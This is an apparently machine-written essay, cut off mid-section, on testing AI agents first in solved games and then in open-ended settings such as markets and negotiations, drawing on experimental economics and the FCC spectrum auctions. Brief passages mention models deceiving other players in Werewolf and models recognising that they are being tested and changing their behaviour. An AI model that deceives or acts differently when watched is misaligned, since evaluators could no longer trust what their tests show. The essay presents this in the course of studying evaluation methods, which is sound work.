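# Testing AI agents in games with known equilibria before testing them in open-ended settings

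## Solved games, open-ended tests and the staged strategy

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that chooses actions to pursue a goal someone has given it. It may send messages, place orders or run other software. When several agents, or agents and people, act in the same setting, each one's outcome depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, and evaluators now use its games as tests. Some propose testing in stages, starting with small games for which anyone can compute the correct play, then moving to markets, negotiations and long tasks with tools, where nobody knows the correct play in advance. Others doubt that results from the small games apply to other settings. Experimental economists have had much the same argument about human subjects for decades.

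### Games, strategies and equilibria

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article defines a game as having at least two players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number, the payoff, to every combination of strategies. The payoff represents how much the player values the outcome, whether that outcome is money, a win or a feeling of guilt. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do at every point where they could face a choice. If the players each choose only once, at the same time, a strategy is a single action.

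The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player does better by defecting in either case, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. This makes defecting a dominant strategy, meaning one that does better than every alternative whatever the others do. But if both players defect, each gets 1 when they could have had 2. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

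Most games have no dominant strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. Any pure strategy, meaning one that involves no randomness, loses here to an opponent who foresees it, so it makes sense to be unpredictable. A player can do this with a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability and chooses randomly according to those probabilities.

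A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect. In matching pennies, it is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random. Some games have several, and the theory alone does not determine which one to expect. A solved game is one whose equilibrium someone has computed, so an evaluator can score play against it.

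Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, because whatever one player wins the other loses. The Prisoner's Dilemma is general-sum, because one player's gain need not be the other's loss, and both can do well or badly together. This difference affects whether a test can treat equilibrium play as optimal. According to *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for training and studying agents in games, researchers often treat it as optimal in two-player zero-sum games because it guarantees the best worst-case return. That guarantee does not generally hold in general-sum games.

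It also matters how often the players meet. In one-shot play they meet once, while in repeated play they play the same game many times and can react to earlier rounds. If everyone knows which round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the last, backward reasoning rules out cooperation. Players defect in the last round because no later round can be affected, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If there is no known last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and suppose a payoff one round later is worth a fraction d of the same payoff now. Steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − d). Defecting brings 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good whenever d is 1/2 or more. An agent that cooperates could therefore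 be making a mistake in the one-shot game but playing an equilibrium in the repeated one, even though the payoff table is the same.

### A zero-sum game worked in full

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. The table shows what Row receives, and Column receives the same amounts with the sign reversed.

| | Column plays action 1 | Column plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays action 1 | 3 | −1 |
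| Row plays action 2 | −2 | 1 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable here, so in equilibrium the players must randomize between their actions. If both play action 1, Column would rather switch to action 2 and win 1 than lose 3. Row would then switch to action 2 too. Column would go back to action 1, and Row would follow.

*Game Theory, Alive*, a textbook by Karlin and Peres, solves games of this type by equalising payoffs. If a player uses both actions in equilibrium, both must have the same average payoff, because otherwise the player would gain by using the better one more often. Each player's mix must therefore leave the opponent indifferent between their two actions.

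Let Row play action 1 with probability x. When Column plays action 1, Row earns 3x − 2(1 − x) = 5x − 2 on average. When Column plays action 2, Row earns −x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2x. Setting these equal gives 7x = 3, so x = 3/7.

Now let Column play action 1 with probability y. Row's action 1 earns 3y − (1 − y) = 4y − 1, and Row's action 2 earns −2y + (1 − y) = 1 − 3y. These are equal when 7y = 2, so y = 2/7.

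Substituting either number back in gives Row an average of 1/7 per play, which is the value of the game. Without mixing, Row could guarantee no more than −1, and Column could hold Row to no less than 1. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that mixing always makes these two limits equal in a two-player zero-sum game. Row secures an average of 1/7 by playing 3/7, even if Column knows the mix beforehand, and Column can likewise prevent Row from averaging more.

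With the answer in hand, an evaluator can score players who miss it. Exploitability is how much the players could gain in total if each switched to a best response, meaning the strategy that earns most against what the other is currently doing. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Write A for the payoff table, p for Row's pair of probabilities and q for Column's. Then Aq lists what each of Row's actions earns against Column's mix, and pA lists what Row receives under each of Column's actions. Row can gain the largest entry of Aq minus the current average payoff. Column can gain the current average payoff minus the smallest entry of pA. Added together, the current payoff cancels:

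exploitability = max over rows of Aq − min over columns of pA

Suppose both players mix evenly between their two actions. Row's action 1 then earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and action 2 earns (−2 + 1)/2 = −1/2, so the maximum is 1. Row's even mix earns (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2 against Column's action 1 and (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 against action 2, so the minimum is 0. Exploitability is the difference between the maximum and the minimum, 1 − 0 = 1.

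A raw score of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing the stakes, and authors rescale it in different ways. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides it by twice the payoff range. The range here is 3 − (−2) = 5, so the even mixers score 0.1. In *OpenSpiel*, the plain sum is called NashConv, and "exploitability" is that sum divided by the number of players, which gives 0.5 here. The table below gives all three versions for several pairs of strategies in the same game.

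| Strategies | Total gain | Divided by 2 players | Divided by twice the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row mixes evenly, Column at equilibrium | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Row at equilibrium, Column mixes evenly | 0.857 | 0.429 | 0.086 |
| Both mix evenly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both always play action 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |

Nie and colleagues count a game as a success if the rescaled score falls below 0.10. Two players who both mix evenly would narrowly fail. A pair in which only Column mixes evenly would pass, even though Row could then average 1 per play, seven times the value of the game, by always playing action 1. The middle rows also show how much each player's error contributes to the total of 1. Row's even mixing accounts for 1/7 and Column's for 6/7. Row has more to gain from switching (3/4, against 1/4 for Column) mainly because Column's mix is poor, so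 the larger gain does not mean that Row made the larger error.

A single move does not reveal a mixed strategy, so Nie and colleagues have the model write down the probabilities for both players, which the software then scores directly. An evaluator who watches play instead needs many rounds. Even over 100 independent plays, the observed frequency of an action with true probability 3/7 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 3/7 reliably from an even split, about 7 points away.

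### The solved game as a fixture

In engineering, a fixture is a device that holds a part, such as a circuit board, in place while a tester feeds it controlled signals. Software testers borrowed the word. According to *About fixtures*, in the documentation for pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, a fixture supplies "a defined, reliable and consistent context for the tests", such as a database loaded with known contents.

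Besides constant surroundings, a tester needs a way to tell right behaviour from wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe how often testers lack an automatic check of correctness, which leaves a human to judge each result. The check is trivial when the right output is known. For example, rules for validating cryptographic modules, reproduced in Mozilla's *VE 09*, require a module to run its algorithms on inputs with known answers when it powers up, and any mismatch counts as a failure.

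Here, a fixture is a test situation with a known correct result that the evaluator holds constant to check an agent or the test equipment itself. A solved game qualifies because its rules and payoffs are fixed and its equilibrium is the correct answer. For zero-sum games of modest size, finding the equilibrium by linear programming takes little computation. Nie and colleagues generate random payoff tables of whole numbers from −9 to 9 and solve each one this way, so they can make as many fixtures as they like. The score is also graded, unlike the pass-or-fail result of a cryptographic self-test.

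Solved games can also expose faults in the test software. Suppose a programmer has accidentally swapped rows and columns in the payoff table above. The software still runs and gives every agent a plausible score. But when two scripted players mix at 3/7 and 2/7, it reports an exploitability of 5/7 instead of 0. No AI model was involved, so the fault must be in the software. Two scripted players who mix evenly would not have exposed the error, because their exploitability is 1 with either table.

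### An agent left to bargain

An open-ended setting is a test that leaves actions, goals or counterparts partly unspecified and has no correct play known in advance. Anthropic's *Project Deal* is a good example. In December 2025 the company had its language model Claude trade employees' belongings on their behalf. NDTV reported that 69 participants each had a budget of $100 in a private marketplace on the messaging service Slack. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into that agent's standing instructions. The agents then posted offers, haggled and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

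Researchers can count the agents' deals, add up the prices and ask participants whether they were pleased (Anthropic found them very enthusiastic), but none of this measures how far the agents were from correct play. There is no payoff table from which to compute that. If a seller would have taken $40 for the snowboard and a buyer would have paid $70, any price in between leaves both better off. Whether $45 is a poor result for the seller depends on what other buyers might have offered, how much the seller cared about a quick sale, and what the instructions said about being friendly to colleagues.

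Some open-ended tests provide a partial benchmark. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and make purchases. The researchers supply synthetic data for both sides, so they can measure the economic welfare that trade produces and compare market outcomes, but it remains unclear what an agent should have said in a given conversation.

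### Two forms of the staged strategy

The staged strategy means evaluating agents in solved games before testing them in open-ended settings. It has two easily confused forms. In the strong form, an agent must pass the games before it takes any open-ended test. For example, an agent that cannot stay near equilibrium in a two-by-two game is not tested in a simulated market. In the weak form, the evaluator runs the games first and records the scores, but goes on to the open-ended tests whatever the results.

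The weak form is justified if the games are cheap to run and occasionally reveal a fault worth knowing about before the expensive test begins. The strong form needs a pass mark and a reason to think that testing an agent below that mark in a realistic setting would be uninformative or dangerous. It also has to justify the delay, since researchers can't learn what the market would reveal about the agent until the games are finished.

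The stages are ordered by how much the evaluator knows about the right answer, so in either form of the strategy the first stage doesn't have to be the easiest. In their survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat tests in matrix games (games that fit in a payoff table) separately from tests in bargaining, pricing and auctions. They say the richer settings are not necessarily harder for language models, because a model can sometimes infer from the text what it would otherwise have to calculate. An agent could fail the first stage and do respectably in the second, and the strong form of the strategy would keep anyone from finding out.

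### What a test result can mean

Much of the dispute turns on a handful of terms from the theory of measurement.

Attributability is how well an evaluator can trace a result to one cause, such as the model, the prompt, the opponent or the test software. If a Claude agent in the Slack marketplace sold a snowboard too cheaply, the cause might be the model's bargaining, the owner's instructions, a skilful buyer's agent or low demand for snowboards. In a small game, the evaluator can replace the opponent with a script, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes.

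Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is supposed to measure. Exploitability, by definition, measures distance from equilibrium. That it also measures "strategic reasoning" is a further claim, and it could be wrong, because an agent may arrive at an equilibrium probability such as 3/7 by working it out, by calling a solver, or by having seen the same payoff table before.

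Ecological validity is the degree to which a test resembles the conditions in which the agent will act. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts behaviour measured separately in another setting. A test can have one without the other, though people often assume they go together. Scores on a game presented as a payoff table, which looks nothing like a market, might still rank agents in the same order as their later earnings from trade. A simulated market with shop names and chatty customers might look realistic, yet its scores might not predict behaviour in any other setting. Researchers can roughly judge resemblance by inspecting the test, but to check its predictions they also have to measure behaviour in the other setting.

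A final distinction is between capability, what an agent can do, and propensity, what it tends to do when it has the choice. If an agent is told to win as much as possible in a zero-sum game, a bad score suggests that it lacked the ability, though it may also have misread the instruction. The same inference is much weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that cooperates may have failed to notice that defection is dominant, or may have noticed and cooperated anyway. The move is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an evaluator has to ask the agent separately to work out the dominant strategy and compare its answer with how it plays.

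## The case for starting with solved games

The argument for testing agents in solved games first has five steps. The examples use the two-by-two game worked out above, in which Row plays action 1 with probability 3/7 in equilibrium.

1. A known answer turns behaviour into a measured error. An agent that plays Row and mixes evenly is 1/14 away from the right probability, and an opponent who noticed could hold it to an average of 0 per play instead of 1/7.
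2. The evaluator can change one feature and leave the rest alone. Renaming the two actions "discount" and "advertise" doesn't alter the payoffs, so 3/7 is still correct. If the agent's mix moves anyway, and does so again in repeated trials, the new words are responsible.
3. Trials are cheap to repeat. With 10,000 plays instead of 100, the standard error on an observed frequency falls from about 5 percentage points to half a point. No company can ask its staff to trade their belongings 10,000 times. Evaluators can also generate new payoff tables or betting games that a model cannot have memorised.
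4. A scripted player can test the equipment before any model does. Two scripts that always choose action 1 should produce an exploitability of exactly 4. If the software reports anything else, the evaluator can repair it before paying for model runs.
5. An agent that fails where everything is explicit gives reason for doubt elsewhere. The game states the actions and the payoffs, whereas in a market the agent has to find out much of this for itself before it can choose well.

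If all five hold, they support at least the weak form of the staged strategy.

### What follows by logic and what needs evidence

Step 1 is true by definition once the evaluator has accepted the equilibrium as the standard. Step 4 is also a matter of logic. A wrong score for a script proves that the software or the script has a fault, but a correct score rules out only the faults that would have changed the score. Step 2 follows from the logic of a controlled comparison, but only for the game in which the evaluator changed the wording. Whether the same wording would matter in a market is a question of fact. Step 3 is also a question of fact, which anyone can check against the bill.

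The argument depends mostly on step 5, which relies on evidence in two ways. First, the evaluator has to be right that the agent failed, rather than something else in the test. *Method in Experiment* (Smith, 2002) describes this problem in economics. An experimenter derives a hypothesis H from a theory T, but the design also relies on auxiliary hypotheses A, for instance that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions are clear. The experimenter is therefore assuming that T and A together imply H. If H turns out to be false, at least one of T and A is false, but the result doesn't show which. For an AI agent, T might be "this agent can reason strategically" and A might include "it understood the prompt".

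Even a genuine failure in the game is a reason to doubt the agent's behaviour in another setting only if that setting requires the same ability. The amount of doubt also depends on how often good agents fail the game and bad ones pass. Experimental economists faced both problems long before anyone tested a language model.

### Induced value

Economists used to consider their subject a science of observation, like astronomy and meteorology. One obstacle to experiments was that market theory predicts prices from the most that buyers would pay and the least that sellers would accept, and nobody can observe those amounts. In 1976 Vernon Smith set out a method he called induced value, in which the experimenter chooses the amounts and pays the subjects accordingly.

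Suppose three buyers can each resell one token to the experimenter, for $5, $4 and $2, and three sellers can each supply one token, at a cost of $1, $3 and $4.50. Each trader's profit is the difference between their own figure and the price they trade at. At any price between $3 and $4, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, so the theory predicts two trades in that range, with a combined profit of 5 + 4 − 1 − 3 = $5. If the $5 buyer instead trades with the $3 seller and the $2 buyer with the $1 seller, the combined profit is $3, or 60% of what was possible. This is step 1 applied to a market. Anthropic's employees also had minimum prices they would accept, but no researcher had set them.

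Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the general version. The experimenter promises buyer i a total of Rᵢ(q) dollars for q units, with each extra unit adding less than the one before. Buying q units at price p leaves the buyer with

Rᵢ(q) − pq

which is largest where Rᵢ′(q) = p, that is, where the last unit brings in just what it costs. Since the experimenter chose Rᵢ, the experimenter knows how much the buyer should want at every price. Adding up the buyers gives the demand of the whole market.

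For this to work, subjects must want the money. Smith's 1982 article *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* lists five conditions, or precepts. Nonsatiation means subjects always prefer more of the reward to less. Saliency means the reward depends on what they do, under rules they understand. Dominance means the reward outweighs the effort, boredom and other private drawbacks of taking part. Privacy means subjects know only their own payoffs, which keeps envy and generosity out of their decisions. These four give the experimenter control. The fifth, parallelism, concerns whether the results hold outside the laboratory.

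Two experiments in the 1980 chapter show why this control is useful. The economist Kenneth Arrow had derived that when demand rises steadily, the price always stays below the market-clearing level. Smith raised the buyers' values each trading period without telling anyone that demand had risen. In the first experiment, with 27 subjects, only one of the 15 contracts in the first three periods was above the equilibrium price. By the fifth period, only one contract was below it. Traders had seen prices rise, expected them to keep rising, and overshot the equilibrium of $3.00. A second group of 47 also overshot. In an ordinary market, nobody would have known the equilibrium, so nobody could have been sure that prices had passed it.

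A language model isn't paid, so an evaluator who writes payoffs into a prompt relies on the instruction to do what cash did for Smith's subjects. Smith considered a similar method, asking people to act as if make-believe profits were real. He thought it could be useful, but expected the results to depend more on the experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task. That is a reason to test several versions of a prompt before drawing conclusions about a model.

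### Parallelism, and the reason for going to the laboratory first

Smith's precept of parallelism holds that what experimenters establish about people and markets in the laboratory also applies outside it, where similar conditions hold and other things are equal. He compared it to the assumption that physical laws are the same everywhere, without which nobody could use laboratory physics to study the stars. But he wrote that whether a regularity survives in a different environment "can only be determined empirically", and he asked economists to follow up firm laboratory results with field tests. Others have since compared laboratory and field behaviour directly.

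Smith also had a reason for running experiments first. In Healy's summary of the 1976 paper, in the lecture slides *Vernon Smith*, experiments pretest a theory before economists turn to field data. Economists who adjust a theory until it fits the field data can no longer use the same data to test it. In the laboratory, they can run a new experiment after each revision and keep the field data untouched. Similarly, if evaluators keep rewriting an AI agent's instructions until it does well in a simulated market, its final score there is a poor guide to how it will do in the next one.

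Smith asked critics who called experiments unrealistic whether the theory under test includes the features that the laboratory leaves out. If it doesn't, the complaint is as much about the theory as about the experiment. He also asked whether any field data suggest that people behave differently outside the laboratory, since the complaint is speculation without them. He added that an experiment should be relevant to its purpose, even if it doesn't resemble the world. Solar eclipses are rare, for example, but nobody objects to using them to test relativity. In the laboratory, two or three sellers of identical goods tend to compete prices down until they make little profit. Smith suggested that this explains why such markets are hard to find, because sellers have a strong incentive to make their products different.

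These are good answers for someone testing a theory. But an evaluator who wants to know how an agent will behave in a market has a different purpose, and by Smith's own criterion the test must be relevant to that purpose. His second question is also less helpful with a new agent, because there may be no field data. Without any, assuming that the agent will behave the same way is as speculative as assuming that it won't.

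### Rehearsing the spectrum auctions

Charles Plott, an economist at Caltech, used Smith's method to design markets. He built what he called test beds, small working versions of a planned market in which people with induced values trade before the real one opens. "You can't imagine exactly what has to be done until you actually see it," he told Caltech Magazine in *The Science of Economics* (2015). The best-known case is the sale of radio licences by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had given them away through hearings and then lotteries. Congress authorised auctions in 1993.

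The licences were difficult to auction because the value of one could depend on who held the others. A licence for Northern California is worth more to a company that can also get Southern California, because customers want their phones to work in both. In September 1993 the FCC proposed to take sealed bids for a nationwide set of licences and then auction the regions one at a time. The nationwide bidder would win if its offer beat the sum of the regional ones. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, Stanford economists advising the telephone company Pacific Bell, wanted to sell all the licences at once, in repeated rounds, until nobody raised a bid.

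Pacific Bell paid for a laboratory comparison in which Caltech students bid for licences that they could resell to the experimenters at set prices. These prices made some combinations worth more than the same licences separately. *FCC to try novel auction for selling personal communication licenses*, a March 1994 press release from Stanford University News Service, gives the results. The table shows how often the nationwide bidder won. An ideal auction would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

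| Design | When the nationwide bidder valued the licences more | When the regional bidders valued them more |
|---|---|---|
| FCC's original proposal | 92% | 53% |
| Simultaneous rounds | 88% | 0% |

The new design was slightly worse in the first case and far better in the second. The experimenters could see this only because they had set the values themselves. The FCC adopted simultaneous rounds on 8 March 1994.

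When Plott's group turned to details, it found an effect that theory had not predicted, which Alexandrova and Northcott describe in *Progress in Economics*. When the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out one by one, some stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they didn't want. The resulting price bubbles were larger when bidders could tell that their rivals were still in, and in a shared room they might be able to tell from the click of a key. The effect of one rule also depended on the other rules and on the software, so Plott tested each combination as a whole.

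The FCC's auction software went through three kinds of test. Students first took part in auctions on the actual program. The researchers then paid the same students to try to wreck an auction, for instance by withdrawing a bid and starting again. Finally, a second program repeated the FCC program's calculations on data from the experimental auctions, so that any disagreement would point to an error. These tests applied the fourth step of the argument for solved games to a real system. *Auctioning off the FCC's Crown Jewels* (Nadin, 2008) reports that, shortly before the first auction, Plott found that the bidding software was flawed and gave the FCC a manual backup he had built with an undergraduate, Antonio Rangel.

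The first auction, in July 1994, lasted five days and raised $617 million for ten licences, as *Money Out of Thin Air* reports. Plott sat on a committee that advised the FCC during the bidding. Laboratory auctions had shown that the time between rounds had little effect on efficiency, so the committee felt free to change it. By 1996 the FCC had held seven auctions and raised $20 billion.

It is harder to tell whether the licences went to the companies that valued them most, because companies keep their valuations secret. The experimenters compared how prices moved in the real auction and in laboratory auctions set up to resemble it. The movements were very similar, and the laboratory prices were efficient, so the experimenters argued that the real prices were too. This argument assumes parallelism, so it can't also be evidence for it. But independent evidence also suggests that the auction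 was efficient, since similar licences sold for similar prices and the winners resold few of them in the following years.

### How much credit the laboratory deserves

The rehearsals did not prevent every problem. Companies could not talk to each other during the sale, but they could use the spare digits in bids above $100 million to send messages about how to divide the market. The FCC responded by fixing the size of bid increments, but suspicions of collusion continued until it hid the bidders' identities in 2008. The rules also let bidders make jump bids, which raise the price by more than necessary, although this behaviour had already appeared in the laboratory. Banks, Olson and colleagues trace its first observation to experiments published in 1988 in *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions*. The experimental economists David Porter and Vernon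 Smith, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, said that several other tricks that surprised the FCC had also been seen first in experiments.

The participants have disagreed about who made the auctions a success. Preston McAfee and John McMillan, theorists who worked on the design, presented it as a triumph of game theory. Alexandrova and Northcott answer that theory often gave conflicting advice and that no model covered the whole auction. Open bidding, for example, reassures bidders that they aren't overpaying but also makes collusion easier. In their view, the experiments justified choosing one complete design. *An Insiders' View of FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Kwerel and Rosston, 2000) credits collaboration between government and academic economists. Nik-Khah's *A tale of two auctions* (2008), based on the FCC's archives, finds the first-hand accounts boastful and says they leave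 out how commercial funding shaped the economists' role. For example, the company that paid for the comparison in the table was the client of the men whose design won.

*Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) gives a more modest account of the timing. Experiments helped with the broad rules, then the software, then running the first auctions, but the FCC had already decided what to sell and when before they began. Nobody ran the same auction without the experiments, so nobody knows how much it would have raised. Earlier failures abroad are only a rough comparison. In New Zealand, a student won a television licence with a bid of $5 and paid nothing because there were no other bids and no minimum price. A minimum price would have fixed that problem without any laboratory experiments.

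The particular faults that laboratory tests found are therefore much stronger evidence of their value than the $20 billion is. The tests exposed a serious bias in one proposed design and a flaw in the software while there was still time to act. A decade later, in 2004, the FCC asked Jacob Goeree of Caltech and Charles Holt of the University of Virginia to test a new format that allowed bids on packages of licences. The format proved too complicated and performed badly, so Goeree devised a simpler one, which the FCC used for part of a 2008 auction that raised $19.6 billion. This was much like the strong form of the staged strategy, because the design that failed in the laboratory was never used in a real auction.

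The auctions are only a partial precedent for starting with solved games. Banks and colleagues point out that there was no equilibrium theory for the FCC auctions. The experimenters did know who valued each licence most, so they could recognise a good outcome without knowing how anyone ought to bid. They were also testing rules and software, with students standing in for the bidders, whereas an AI evaluator tests the player. Their later test beds ran the program that the real auction would use. This supports rehearsing a market with known values more than it supports testing in two-by-two games. Plott also found that each rule's effect depended on the others. That is a reason for caution about step 2, because a change that matters in one small game may have no effect, or a different one, in a larger system.

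### Games as tests of AI models

Machine-learning researchers have long used games and small diagnostic tasks to measure progress. Google DeepMind has used Atari games, Go (with AlphaGo) and StarCraft (with AlphaStar). In August 2025 the company and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena, where general-purpose language models play each other, at first in chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a model has solved a problem or remembered the answer, and that they no longer distinguish between models once models score near 100%. Human judges avoid both problems but bring in their own preferences. A game has a clear winner, and it gets harder as the opponents improve. The organisers publish the software that connects the models to the games and run more than a hundred matches between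 each pair of models.

Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly (2026) observes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that chess players can see the whole position, while people making real decisions seldom have all the facts. Poker players have to judge risk without seeing their opponents' cards. In Werewolf, the villagers talk to work out which players are secretly werewolves, and the werewolves try to mislead them. Models play both roles, so researchers can test how well a model detects manipulation and how well it deceives, without harming anyone. Kelly calls such games "controlled sandbox environments" for studying agent safety and says they offer insight into how models will behave once deployed.

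These reasons match the second and third steps of the argument fairly well, but Game Arena mostly doesn't use the first. A win shows that one model beat another, not how far either was from correct play, which nobody has computed for full-scale chess or for the no-limit poker in the tournament. The claim about deployed behaviour again assumes parallelism, and Kelly offers no field data for it. Google's posts support using games, but they don't propose holding back realistic tests until a model has done well in them, so they leave open whether games should come first.

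A second group of researchers draws on behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, including how many steps ahead they think about one another. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 22 language models, trying to separate a model's underlying reasoning from the influence of context. It argues that most evaluations rely too heavily on Nash equilibrium and reveal little about why a model made its choices. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reasoned most deeply, though longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions. Those models are now well behind the best, so the ranking matters less than the method. When the models adopted an assigned demographic identity, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did better with a female one, while Gemini 2.0 reasoned less well with some sexual-minority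 identities. These identities had no bearing on the payoffs, but in an open-ended negotiation they might reasonably change what an agent wants or how others treat it, and a researcher would have trouble telling a sensible adjustment from a mistake.

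## The case against relying on solved games

Cecilia Elena Tilli is an associate director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* addresses the danger that even well-behaved agents may fail to cooperate once many of them act for different people. In it, Tilli argues that another round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to help. Tilli grants that classic games illustrate the danger and that their results are easy to classify as cooperative or not. But an agent's cooperation in such a game is weak evidence that it will cooperate elsewhere, for four reasons.

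The games are too simple. A result from two players with two moves each is easy to interpret because the game leaves so much out, but the missing parts may decide what happens in a real dispute. The economists Steven Levitt and John List raised similar doubts about laboratory games with people. When agents fail in a more detailed scenario, though, a researcher can't easily tell whether they were uncooperative or reasoned badly. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) makes the milder criticism that results from simple Prisoner's Dilemma tests take more work to apply to real negotiations.

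An agent's behaviour also depends heavily on framing, meaning the wording and story used to present a game. If a new story changes the agent's move while the payoffs stay the same, the evaluator has learned more about the effect of the story than about the agent's strategy. The classic games probably also appear in models' training data, so an agent may just be repeating a familiar answer. Random payoff tables like those of Nie and colleagues reduce the risk of memorised answers but not the effect of framing.

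Incompetence can look like cooperation. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier by tossing coins. They cooperate half the time and average 1.5 each, while two players at equilibrium get 1 each. An evaluator who counts cooperative moves would call the coin-tossers fairly cooperative, although neither has a goal. Measuring exploitability doesn't help, because it is 1 for the coin-tossers and 2 for two agents that always cooperate, so deliberate cooperators look further from equilibrium than agents that choose at random. Tilli fears that people will take accidental cooperation as evidence of safety.

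Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Tilli thinks this risk is greatest when the simulated scenario is very unlike the settings where people now use agents.

Not all of these objections apply to every solved game. Tilli is writing about cooperation, so the point about incompetence concerns general-sum games. A zero-sum game has no cooperation to misread, and an agent that plays an action half the time when it should play it 3/7 of the time gets a worse score. The problem should also shrink as models become better strategists, which Tilli expects. Framing and test recognition are harder to dismiss, but they are also problems for tests in simulated markets.

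### Testing one property at a time

Tilli would replace the games with tests of separate properties, such as whether an agent keeps its promises. Researchers would measure each property using many small tasks with different wording, and study how it affects the outcome when agents interact. With many tasks, no single story dominates the result, and evaluators can check separately whether the agent was able to do what the task required. Tilli also expects some of these tasks to be harder to recognise as tests.

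The list of properties comes from a workshop at the 2025 Cooperative AI Summer Retreat. It has 27 entries in five clusters.

| Cluster | Properties |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Alignment, altruism, positional preferences (such as spite), impartiality, discounting of future rewards |
| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind, judging whom to trust, self-awareness, baseline assumptions about unknown agents |
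| Communication and commitments | Transparency, credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Accountability, understanding of social norms, compliance with norms, sanctioning of others, establishment of institutions |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Goal-directedness, consistency, rationality and decision theory, identifying equilibria, seeking improvements that leave nobody worse off, assessing coalitions, exploitability |

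Exploitability here has its everyday meaning of how easily others can take advantage of the agent. Tilli doesn't claim that every property on the list is desirable. For instance, persuasiveness could help an agent settle a dispute or cheat its counterpart.

Under this approach, researchers would base an evaluation on property tests rather than on matrix games or whole simulated scenarios, and would use simulations to check the tests' predictions. For example, if property tests suggest that one group of agents will share a reservoir successfully and another will drain it, researchers can simulate the reservoir. If both groups drain it, something is wrong with the properties or with how the researchers measured them. Solved games could still have a small role, since identifying equilibria is one of the 27 properties and a game with a computed answer is an obvious way to test it.

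Tilli admits not knowing how much the approach depends on exact definitions. If researchers have overlooked an important property or defined it badly, earlier results may lose much of their value. Agents may also show a property with some counterparts but not others. Tilli's *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), a later workshop version, adds "interactive" properties that appear only in relation to other agents, which evaluators cannot measure by testing an agent alone. Even the original list contains 351 pairs of properties, and any pair might combine in unexpected ways.

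The evidence is also thin so far. Tilli cites one example of each kind of work. In one, agents that considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did reached more sustainable outcomes. In the other, a different group of researchers built a set of questions that tests reasoning about decision theory. Neither shows that a set of property scores can predict how a group of agents will behave.

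### What a payoff table leaves out

A more direct argument for realistic trials is that they can reveal failures that solved games may miss. A payoff table lists every action in advance, so an agent can't surprise the evaluator by doing something that isn't on it. Some failures appear only after days of work, and others only in free conversation or among more than two parties. Others require tools. For example, an agent can't send customers' money to the wrong account unless it handles payments.

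*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) makes a general version of this argument. Benchmarks favour tasks that are precisely specified, automatically graded, quick and cheap to run, and easy for developers to optimise for, so scores can overstate or understate what an agent does in actual use. A two-by-two game has all of these features. The paper proposes adding long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers study closely in small numbers, alongside benchmarks. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 show what such tests can find.

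### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

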